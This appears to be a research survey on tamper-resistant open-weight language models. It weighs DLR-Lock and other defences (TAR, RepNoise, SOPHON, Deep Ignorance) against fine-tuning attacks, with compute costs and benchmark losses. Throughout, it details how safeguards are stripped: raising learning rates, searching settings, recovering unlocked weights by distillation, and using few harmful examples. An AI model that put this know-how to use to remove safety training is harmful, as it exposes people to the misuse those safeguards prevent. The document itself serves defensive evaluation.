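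Some defences leave out this kind of attack. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which concerns models with a small, protected set of safety-critical weights, excludes attackers who replace or retrain those weights because doing so is "substantially more expensive" than ordinary fine-tuning. To measure that expense, Sakamoto and colleagues ran their own two-phase pipeline in reverse with various amounts of training in each phase, and scored every recovered model on the same 819,000 tokens of held-out text.

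The least compute-intensive run to reach the lowest band of perplexity used about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. Locking the model took 6.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, so undoing the lock takes about a fifth more computation than applying it. It also takes about 50 times as much computation as one 5,000-step fine-tuning run on the unlocked model, which uses about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOPs.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard more like full retraining than like a few steps of fine-tuning. By that standard, a fifth of a compute-optimal pretraining budget is less substantial than it looks, because the fraction depends on the Chinchilla rule and developers usually train small models for far longer. Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained their own 0.6-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, and the same amount of computation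 would be about 1.5% of that pretraining.

They call 7.5 × 10^18 a lower bound because perplexity was still falling at the largest budget they tried, so the recovery was incomplete. It is a lower bound for complete recovery by their method, but an attacker may need less, because someone may find a more efficient method or the attacker may be satisfied with an incomplete recovery. The study covered one locked model and one recovery pipeline.

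They also argue that the attacker can't be sure of success. The provider first trains each DLR-Net to imitate an ordinary feed-forward block, so at that stage an ordinary block that does the same job exists. The provider then trains all the DLR-Nets together, and they learn to cancel one another's errors. Each one drifts away from the block it replaced, perhaps to a function that no ordinary block of that size can reproduce. An attacker who imitates the DLR-Nets one by one therefore has no guarantee that a good match exists and no clear point at which to stop.

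Sakamoto and colleagues present this as an argument about what the attacker can rely on, and they haven't measured any penalty from it. It seems unlikely to deter many people. The attacker has both models and can measure the recovery's progress directly by comparing their predictions on any text. The attacker also needs only a whole model that works, even if its blocks differ from the originals.

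### What the provider's private text is worth

All of these costs assume that the attacker has Nemotron-CC, the web text Sakamoto and colleagues used to lock the model. A real provider would lock its model on its own pretraining text and could keep that text private. To see how much this matters, they repeated the recovery with cleaned and raw versions of C4, an older collection of web text. In these runs, they skipped the block-by-block phase and trained the whole model directly on the teacher's predictions.

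After 10 billion tokens and 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, the recovered model had a perplexity of 15.20 with Nemotron-CC, 15.70 with cleaned C4 and 16.05 with raw C4. Perplexity was still falling in all three cases, and Nemotron-CC, the matched text, gave the lowest perplexity at every budget shown.

The penalty in loss is small, at 0.03 for cleaned C4 and 0.05 for raw C4. Direct fine-tuning of the locked model leaves a gap of 0.16 to the unlocked one, though the comparison is rough because the two gaps come from different text. The test may also exaggerate the penalty. If the held-out text came from Nemotron-CC, as in the matching tests of the locking procedure, it would favour the model trained on Nemotron-CC, whatever the attacker wanted the model for.

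Better text also seems to help when it isn't the provider's, since cleaned C4 did better than raw C4. Nemotron-CC is public, so an attacker would not be limited to C4. A provider that trained mostly on public web pages would have less of an advantage than one with a large amount of specialised or licensed text.

The compute budget in this test is large, though. It is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPs before counting the teacher's forward passes, or about two thirds of the compute-optimal pretraining budget for a model this size. Including those passes brings it to nearly the full pretraining budget. An attacker with that much compute could almost train a comparable model from scratch.

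### When recovery pays

Suppose that a task costs 1 unit on the unlocked model and κ units on the locked one, and that recovery costs R units. An attacker with N tasks pays κN by fine-tuning the locked model each time, or R + N by recovering an unlocked model first. The two are equal when

N = R ÷ (κ − 1).

With R = 50 and κ = 6.4, the ratio of FLOPs in the main test, recovering the model first saves compute after about 9 tasks. With κ = 109, the ratio of GPU-hours, the threshold is less than half a task, so even an attacker with a single task would save compute by recovering the model first. This contradicts Sakamoto and colleagues' claim that an attacker with one task has no reason to do so.

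The contradiction comes from mixing units. R counts FLOPs and leaves out the teacher's forward passes because the attacker can store and reuse the results. Computing them once still takes about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and including this raises R from about 50 to 73. The figure of 109 is a ratio of GPU-hours with slow, untuned software, which would slow the teacher down as well.

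R and κ also use different task sizes. R is measured in full 5,000-step runs, while both values of κ refer to the locked model's best loss, which the unlocked model reached with 4.8 times fewer tokens. If the locked model needed its whole run to reach that loss, the same task on the unlocked model takes only about 0.21 of a run.

The unit throughout the table is one full fine-tuning run on the unlocked model. The GPU times are based on step times that Sakamoto and colleagues measured on an H100. Recovery processes about 60 times as many tokens as a fine-tuning run, and each recovery step consists of an ordinary training step plus a forward pass through the locked model. With untuned software, the training step takes 221 milliseconds and the forward pass takes 694. With compiled training code and the provider's fast code for the forward pass, they take 190 and 105 milliseconds. The GPU times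 leave out the block-by-block phase, which would add somewhat to the recovery time.

| Unit of cost | Recovery | One task, locked model | Same task, unlocked model | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, without the teacher | 51 | 1.33 | 0.21 | 45 |
| FLOPs, with the teacher | 73 | 1.33 | 0.21 | 65 |
| GPU time, untuned software | about 250 | 24.1 | 0.21 | about 10 |
| GPU time, compiled software | about 93 | 5.3 | 0.21 | about 18 |

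These are estimates from published measurements, and nobody has timed a whole recovery against a series of fine-tuning runs. But the break-even point in every row is well above one task, so the claim that a single task doesn't justify recovery holds for an attacker who would be satisfied with the locked model's best loss.

It is weaker for an attacker who wants more than that. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss at any of the learning rates tried, so there is no measurement of how much compute direct fine-tuning would need to get there. An attacker with one demanding task might find recovery worth 50 or 100 runs. It is unknown whether this would work, because Sakamoto and colleagues measured how well the recovered models predict text but did not fine-tune them.

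The size of a job matters as much as the number of jobs. Based on the first row of the table, if the ratios stayed the same for longer runs, one job of about 1.9 billion tokens would justify recovery, just as 45 jobs of 41 million would. Adapting a model to a new language might take a job that large. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals probably needs far less data, and would do better to fine-tune the locked model and accept the overhead.

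A high break-even point can therefore mean either that the lock is strong or that fine-tuning the locked model directly takes so little compute that the attacker has no reason to try anything else. A lone attacker can fine-tune the locked model with 1.33 runs' worth of FLOPs, or about 5 runs' worth of GPU time with compiled software, and get a model somewhat worse than the unlocked one would have given.

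A group's count includes every member's tasks. Ten people with five tasks each have 50 tasks, which is past the break-even point in three of the four rows. They don't need to agree in advance, because one person who recovers the model for private reasons can upload it.

### Attacks without a published test

An attacker could recover some of the blocks and leave the others locked. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test this, but they reason that both the compute needed for recovery and the remaining strength of the lock would fall between the two cases they measured. That seems right, but the attacker cares about the total compute for recovery and fine-tuning, which can be lower with partial recovery than in either of those cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the blocks caused three quarters of the extra compute in fine-tuning. Recovering only those blocks would save compute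 overall after about 30 tasks, compared with 45 for full recovery. If every block contributes equally, partial recovery has no such advantage.

Recovery has also not been tested on larger models. It might still take about as much compute as 50 fine-tuning runs, because the computation per token grows with the model in both cases, but it could take a much smaller share of the compute used for pretraining. A compute-optimal pretraining run for a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 160 billion tokens. If the 2.5 billion tokens that sufficed at 0.6 billion parameters were also enough at 8 billion, recovery would take less than 2% of the pretraining compute, compared with about a fifth for the small model. A larger model may well need more tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues locked their models with the same number of distillation tokens at every size and found that the 8-billion-parameter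 Qwen3 lost more quality, which suggests that imitation gets harder as models grow.

Nobody outside the group that designed DLR-Lock appears to have published an attack on it. The nearest independent evidence concerns other defences. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four of them lost much of their protection when the attacker departed from the setup their designers had prepared for. Those defences train a model against a simulated attacker, which DLR-Lock does not do, so the result may not apply to it.

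## Stress tests of other defences with larger training budgets

Outside researchers have tested older defences against fine-tuning much more than they have tested DLR-Lock. Most of these defences retrain a model's weights without changing its architecture, so each step of fine-tuning takes as much computation as before. They can therefore add to an attacker's work only by requiring more steps or more examples. Testers can easily overestimate the added work, because the number of steps needed depends on how they set up the attack. Several defences that had withstood hundreds of steps failed within a few dozen at a higher learning rate.

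### Fine-tuning as costly as starting afresh

Henderson and colleagues measured what the published weights save an attacker over training from scratch, and a self-destructing model should bring that saving to zero or below. In compute, the saving is

S_compute = C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p),

where θ stands for the published weights, θ_r for random ones, and C for the compute it takes to reach performance p. For an attacker with only n examples, the saving is a difference in performance:

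S_data = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n)).

D_n is the set of n examples, f is a way of fine-tuning, and M scores the result.

They tested the data version on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to keep recognising a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. On the original biographies, a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining could offer almost no further advantage. The researchers therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their".

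Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates the attack during training. At each of 50,000 steps, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The defender then adjusts the original weights to make that attack less effective while keeping the model good at recognising professions. In the final test, the attacker did about as well starting from the protected weights as from random ones at every dataset size. Simulating 16 attack steps was enough, although the real attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method that removed gender information without simulating an attacker had no apparent effect.

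*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) extended to image models the goal of making fine-tuning on a forbidden task take at least as much effort as training from scratch. It also simulated attackers, for 50 steps at a time. In one test, a classifier was pretrained on ten simple classes of photographs and then protected against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a different set of ten classes. After 5,000 steps, fine-tuning the original model gave an accuracy of 85.1%, training from scratch gave 62.7%, and the best attack on the protected model gave 15.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. The defence cut S_data, the benefit of pretraining to the attacker, from 22.4 percentage points to minus 47.5.

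A saving that far below zero is a reason for caution, because an attacker can always overwrite the weights with random numbers, retrain and reach 62.7%. The result mostly shows that the tested attacks made poor use of the protected weights. Deng and colleagues tried resetting the last layer, but resetting more of the network might have worked better. Training from scratch was also easy in this setting, since a new model reached 49.1% after 250 steps. In a second test, on an image-generation model, the attacker's loss on faces was still falling when the run ended. It was 0.913 after one pass through the data, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20, compared with 0.479 for training from scratch.

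Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues applied the approach to large language models with TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model against simulated attacks that fine-tune all of its weights for a fixed number of steps. It has done badly in the main later comparisons. MLAC and SOPHON don't appear in those comparisons, so most of the evidence for them still comes from their designers.

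Qi and colleagues reran the published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. An attacker could make any of these changes without spending more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did not use TAR as a baseline because it needed a lot of compute, was delicate, and in earlier tests had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

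### How a learning rate can create an apparent cost

Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences while testing SpecDef. Most of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treated to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. They fine-tuned each model until it correctly answered more than 60% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing any. They repeated the attack at five learning rates, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average number of steps this took at four of those rates for some of the models. ELM and RMU are methods for making a model unlearn a topic.

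| Model | Accuracy before attack | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 41% | not given | not given | over 510 | 126 |

The table has "over 510" where the paper prints 510, because those runs all ended below 60% and the testers evidently stopped at 510 steps. A tester who had tried only the lowest learning rate could have reported that TAR withstood more than 500 steps of fine-tuning, though it lasted about 66 steps at ten times that rate.

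The learning rate matters so much because it sets how far the weights can move. Rosati and colleagues used a version of Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. After 510 steps at 10^-6, a weight could have moved by about 0.0005. TAR failed after 126 steps at 5 × 10^-6 and after 66 steps at 10^-5, when a weight could have moved by about 0.0006 and 0.0007 respectively. The weights may have needed to move about that far, in which case the slowest run stopped a little too soon. This is a loose estimate, since the model's accuracy at step 510 was still only 31%.

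Rosati and colleagues also note that many language models fail to learn at all at learning rates below 10^-6, so a test at such a rate is close to no attack. The threshold differs between models. For the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without filtering, the lowest useful rate was about 10^-5, which explains the missing entries in the last row. The filtered model held for 510 steps at 10^-5, but broke in about 126 steps at a rate three times higher.

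The locking factor compares the best attack on each model. For TAR it is 6.6, because the best attack took 66 steps, against 10 for the undefended model. That ratio would be respectable if fine-tuning took long, but 66 steps is very little work. It probably also overstates TAR's resistance, because the undefended model started at 48% and had less to learn. RepNoise's ratio falls from more than 5.5 at the lowest learning rate to 1.5 at 10^-5.

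### What Deep Ignorance withstood

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of the model. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. An attacker can't recover hidden knowledge from a filtered model and has to train it on the missing text, so this defence comes closest to Henderson and colleagues' aim of giving the attacker no advantage over training a model from scratch.

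In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10^-5. This took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. The models resisted throughout, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining had withstood. The attack still used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining.

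The results for 10,000 steps at one learning rate and 126 steps at a slightly higher one are hard to reconcile. The difference in rates is too small to explain the gap, so the tests probably measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Rosati and colleagues report accuracy on WMDP-Bio without mentioning such precautions.

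Their target of 60% is also higher than the score of the unfiltered model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until it reached about 50%. A filtered model that passes 60% after 126 steps has therefore done more than recover what the filter removed, and may have learned how to answer this kind of question. The undefended Llama's jump from 48% to over 60% in 10 steps also suggests this, because 10 steps leave little time to learn much biology. The 126-step result is good evidence that the defence doesn't protect the test score, but weaker evidence that the model regained the missing knowledge.

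Even if a filtered model fully resisted fine-tuning, it could still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem. But none of the models, with either defence or both, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it passages containing the answers.

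### Cost curves and fifteen defences

Testing a model after a single number of training steps doesn't show how it changed earlier in the attack or what would happen if training continued. Zloczower and colleagues instead drew cost curves, which show how harmful and how capable a model is at many points during an attack. They borrowed the idea from research on fooling image classifiers, where Carlini and colleagues had recommended plotting an attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length makes no difference, since few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

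Before running any attacks, Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by aim and by method. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, which they call anchoring. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, let the model learn it but try to make its general abilities collapse at the same time. They call this self-destruction, but use the term more narrowly than Henderson and colleagues, so MLAC counts as anchoring. The defences use four kinds of training objective, and KT-IPA combines two of them.

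| Training objective | What stands in for the attacker | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stable basin | Small, bounded changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | The model's internal features at the time of the defence | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | A trained link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

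The look-ahead objective has the form

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

where L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, R penalises whatever the defender does not want to find there, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in this objective constrains the weights beyond the simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues make the same point about the other three kinds. A stable basin has an edge, and a trained link between two behaviours can weaken under further training. Once the provider has released the weights, nobody can repair the protection, while the attacker can go on training.

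The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size, which has to be measured experimentally for each defence. MLAC's protection lasted through attacks of up to 1,000 steps after a rehearsal of 16 steps, and SOPHON's lasted through 5,000 steps after a rehearsal of 50.

For their own experiment, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Every attack used LoRA to train for three passes (3,375 steps) over 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. At 21 points during each run, they measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for a harmful request.

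All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is a better test of the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the data, over the same range of tokens as in the undefended model, so the defences did not delay it much either.

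The attacks affected the models' capabilities differently. Llama-2-7B with the Vaccine defence went from a harmfulness of 0.013 to 0.393, while its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537. Zephyr-7B with CTRAP became very harmful, at 0.521, and its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The attack on Qwen3-8B with VAA arguably failed, because harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, by which point capability was down to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

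The exception was VAA on Zephyr, which scored no higher than 0.069 for harmfulness at any learning rate. But the defence had lowered the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether it would survive a longer attack. They ran each setting with one random seed, always used the same harmful examples, and tested no defence based on information removal. At no more than 512 tokens per example, their longest attack used at most 14 million tokens, only about a third of one of Sakamoto and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

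To rank many defences, one could reduce each curve to a single number, a tamper resistance integral, which is the area between the defended and undefended models' harmfulness curves over the whole run. This would credit a defence for delaying the attacker, which a final score ignores. But the area can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended model's harmfulness is 0.5 throughout. One defended model stays at 0 for the first half of the run and then jumps to 0.5, while another stays at 0.25 throughout. Both have the same area, but the attacker completely removes the first defence after half the run and never completely removes the second. The result also depends on where the tester ends the run and whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic. An attacker can also keep the most harmful saved copy, so the peak of a curve may matter more than its average.

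### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* varied the settings much more widely. For each model and each of nine attacks, it ran its 40 trials and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the winning trial for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and its harmful answers would have been of little use.

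Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, far above the 0.528 that undefended Llama-3.1 reached in Zloczower and colleagues' runs. Different prompts and scoring may explain some of that gap, but the gap suggests that testing three learning rates and one dataset doesn't show the worst an attacker can do.

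Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. It also reduced the model's capability the most. Before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. When the *TamperBench* team applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of them and had no effect on the other two. None of the six other defences they tried on the same three models withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

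They also showed that testing a defence only against a weak attack can make its protection look nearly complete. They ran a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, and tuned two defences against it. Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

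*TamperBench* measures how much harm an attacker can cause, but not the resources the attack requires. Its search uses a lot of compute, at 360 runs per model, though an attacker wouldn't need all of them. Most of the attacks that changed the weights worked about equally well, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, so a few trials of almost any of them might be enough.

### Private-mask pretraining

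The method in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* requires no knowledge of the attacker's task, unlike SOPHON or TAR. After 500 warm-up steps, the provider selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and trains only those for the rest of pretraining. The other 30% keep their random starting values, though the model still uses them when it runs. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the private mask that identifies the trained weights changes both groups, which should disrupt what the trained weights have learned. The mathematical argument for this assumes that the loss curves more sharply along the untrained weights than along the trained ones.

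The experiments used GLUE, a set of language tasks. On one task, judging whether a film review is positive, full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an ordinary TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from 50.7% to 83.1%, and that of a masked one from 50.8% to 76.0%. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, the ordinary model went from 50.6% to 79.4% and the masked one from 50.7% to 63.8%. The mask makes fine-tuning less effective, but the masked model still gained about 25 points on film reviews, so "non-fine-tunable" is too strong a name for it.

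The researchers take the similar scores before fine-tuning as evidence that the mask doesn't harm the model's abilities, but those scores are near chance. Film reviews and QNLI have two possible answers, and every model scored between 48% and 51% on them. Two models that are both guessing will score alike even if the mask has harmed one of them. This objection applies less to the results after fine-tuning, because most of TinyLlama's scores there are well above chance.

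GPT-2, the other model tested, often scored close to chance even after fine-tuning. On MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, it scored 68.38% after one kind of fine-tuning, while the ordinary TinyLlama had scored 31.62% before any. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no. The comparison also stops after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much longer an attacker would have to train to make up the difference.

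### What a cost measurement must report

A step count means little without the number of tokens in each step. Zloczower and colleagues used at most 4,096 tokens per step, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 33,000. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues therefore used three times as many steps but at least 22 times as many tokens. The computation per token also depends on model size and sequence length. O'Brien and colleagues report their hardware and hours, so readers can calculate the cost. Zloczower and colleagues give no total in GPU-hours because their records of training time left out some of the work.

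The report must also define the attacker's goal as a level of harmfulness together with a minimum level of general ability. Without that minimum, a tester can count a model too damaged to be useful as a successful attack. A run that ends before reaching the goal gives only a lower limit on the training budget needed, and only for the setting tested.

The total for both models should include the steps spent searching for settings. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, running all five learning rates took 844 steps for TAR and 173 for the undefended Llama, a ratio of about 4.9, compared with 6.6 at the best rates. The larger ratio could be used for an attacker who already knows which settings work, and the smaller one for an attacker who doesn't. Results also vary with the random seed. For GradDiff, an unlearning method in the same comparison, the average at a learning rate of 5 × 10^-6 was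 223 steps with a spread of 248, so the result of a single run could have been far from the average.

A report should also give the number of distinct examples, because repeating the same data is different from having more of it. Zloczower and colleagues' attack showed the model 27,000 examples, of which only 9,000 were distinct. An attacker may need very few. In a preliminary test with larger models, the *TamperBench* team raised the undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93 with 64 examples.

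## Measurements of what the lock costs its owner and its users

The measurements so far cover the burden on attackers. A lock also burdens the provider and the model's ordinary users, and a provider that finds this burden too great will release the model unlocked. With DLR-Lock, the model loses some of its knowledge and runs more slowly. How much this affects users depends on the model's size and what they use it for.

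### What the locked models lose

Sakamoto and colleagues compared each model with its locked version on standard benchmarks. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after locking for three Qwen3 models and three models that the Apple researchers pretrained themselves.

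| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 40.3 → 36.8 | 55.9 → 50.7 | 47.3 → 43.5 | 67.3 → 65.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 55.4 → 48.5 | 70.2 → 68.1 | 60.4 → 56.2 | 72.3 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 73.0 → 58.1 | 80.9 → 76.9 | 74.9 → 70.1 | 77.8 → 75.7 |
| Apple, 0.6B | 24.8 → 23.1 | 52.1 → 50.5 | 40.9 → 39.3 | 67.5 → 66.2 |
| Apple, 1.7B | 24.7 → 24.2 | 60.4 → 60.1 | 54.1 → 52.4 | 71.3 → 70.1 |
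| Apple, 8B | 24.7 → 24.4 | 56.4 → 56.2 | 46.1 → 44.7 | 69.8 → 69.4 |

Locking lowers MMLU scores by 3.5 points in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 14.9 in the largest. Part of the difference arises because the larger models originally scored further above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Qwen3-0.6B was only 15 points above that level before locking. As a share of the margin above guessing, the loss is 23% for the two smaller models and 31% for the largest.

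That still leaves the locked Qwen3-8B at 58.1%, not far above the unlocked 1.7B model's 55.4%. Someone who mainly needs factual knowledge would get nearly as much from an unlocked model about a fifth of the size. But the locked 8B model is clearly better on the other three tests.

Perplexity is a poor indicator of this problem, since the locked Qwen3-1.7B predicts web text and Wikipedia articles almost exactly as well as the original but lost 6.9 points on MMLU. Sakamoto and colleagues' definition of utility preservation allows a small tolerance on every task, and they say their procedure satisfies it by construction. The 8B result is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the tolerance is very large.

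They offer two explanations. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on unpublished text, while the DLR-Nets learned to imitate Qwen3 on Nemotron-CC, where some of its knowledge may rarely have come up. The second phase of distillation also used 0.82 billion tokens for every model, about 1.4 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 0.1 for the largest.

Sakamoto and colleagues intended the Apple models to separate these explanations. They pretrained and locked the models on the same text, Nemotron-CC, which rules out a mismatch between the two stages' data. But the models scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, no better than guessing, so they had no measurable knowledge to lose. The researchers acknowledge that this setting alone can't establish the cause, but elsewhere in the paper they treat it as ruling out everything except the budget.

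The other tests give the data explanation some support. The two 0.6B models had similar scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA before locking, which lowered the Apple model's scores by 1.6 and 1.3 points and Qwen3's by 5.2 and 2.0. The perplexity results for the 1.7B models are evidence against it, since locking raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles by about 1 for the Apple model and barely changed it for Qwen3. The Apple 8B model is also a poor proxy for a capable large model, because it did worse than the Apple 1.7B model on all three of the informative tests.

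A more direct test would be to distill the locked Qwen3-8B for longer and see whether its MMLU score recovers. The researchers ran the second phase three times as long on Qwen3-0.6B, which brought its Wikipedia perplexity back to the original's 21.5, but they report no MMLU score for that run. Until someone measures MMLU after longer distillation, it also remains possible that DLR-Nets are worse at storing facts than the blocks they replace.

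The benchmarks leave out some things a provider would want to know. None of them checks whether the locked model still refuses harmful requests. Only one, the school mathematics test GSM8K, requires the model to write out an answer. The researchers report GSM8K results only for the Apple models, which solved fewer than 3% of the problems with or without the lock.

### How much slower the locked model runs

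The long chain of small operations in a DLR-Net slows ordinary use as well as training. With untuned software and a batch of 8,192 tokens, a forward pass took 11.6 times as long in the locked Qwen3-0.6B as in the original.

Compilation shortens the delay by recording the series of operations and replaying it with one command. Sakamoto and colleagues also wrote custom kernels, the small programs that run on the processor, to keep each token's vector on the chip while it passes through the thin layers, so the processor mostly reads only the thin matrices from memory. Together these measures reduced the ratio from 11.6 to just under 2, compared with a compiled version of the original. A single DLR-Net, timed outside the model, still takes roughly two to five times as long as the block it replaces. The ratio falls with larger models and batches because bigger multiplications use the processor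 more efficiently.

The lock doesn't change how long attention takes. Attention accounts for more of a complete model's running time as the text gets longer, so the lock causes a smaller relative slowdown on longer texts. The table shows this for Qwen3-8B during prefill, the pass in which the model reads a prompt before it starts to answer. Each figure is the locked model's time divided by the original's, for DLR-Nets of four depths. Every test processed about 32,000 tokens in total, from 32 prompts at once in the first row to a single prompt in the last.

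| Tokens per prompt | 143 layers | 71 layers | 35 layers | 17 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.35 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| 8,192 | 1.64 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 32,768 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The provider can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by choosing shallower DLR-Nets with wider layers. This doesn't seem to reduce quality: the Apple 1.7B model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles was between 19.0 and 19.4 at every depth from 1 to 142 layers, compared with 18.2 before locking. But a shallow lock weakens the barrier to fine-tuning because it adds much less activation memory and training time, though fine-tuning reached about the same loss at every depth.

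The table is less representative of a user who sends one short prompt at a time. At the deepest setting, a single prompt of 1,024 tokens took 3.46 times as long on the locked 8B model, and one of 128 tokens took 5.91 times as long. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 2.69 and 5.16. The larger model slows down more even though each of its blocks has less overhead, probably because feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of its weights, compared with 44% in the smaller one.

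Sakamoto and colleagues report no timings for token-by-token generation, which often accounts for most of a user's wait. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it normally needs another pass for every token it writes. In the locked 8B model, each pass goes through 5,148 thin layers in sequence. The prefill tests suggest that the lock slows generation most, because the relative slowdown grows as the number of tokens per pass falls. Even a server that writes answers for 64 users at once handles only 64 tokens per pass, half as many as in the smallest full-model test. At the deepest setting, generation may well take several times as long as on the original model, but this is an extrapolation that still needs to be tested.

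All the timings come from an NVIDIA H100. Sakamoto and colleagues say their lock preserves benefits of open weights, including portability across hardware. The model will run on other processors, but users may have to adapt the custom kernels or accept a slowdown closer to that of the untuned code.

### What the provider spends on locking

Locking Qwen3-0.6B with the default settings takes 6.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, split about equally between the two phases. This excludes running the original model to produce the outputs that the DLR-Nets imitate, which would add roughly half as much again. The 6.3 × 10^18 FLOPs are about a seventh of the compute for a compute-optimal pretraining run of a model this size, and just over 1% of the compute for a run on 140 billion tokens.

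Most of the improvement in the second phase comes early. The table shows the results of lengthening that phase while keeping the first at 500,000 steps.

| Steps in second phase | Total FLOPs | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 26.9 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 25.1 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 × 10^18 | 23.5 |
| 300,000 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 21.5 |

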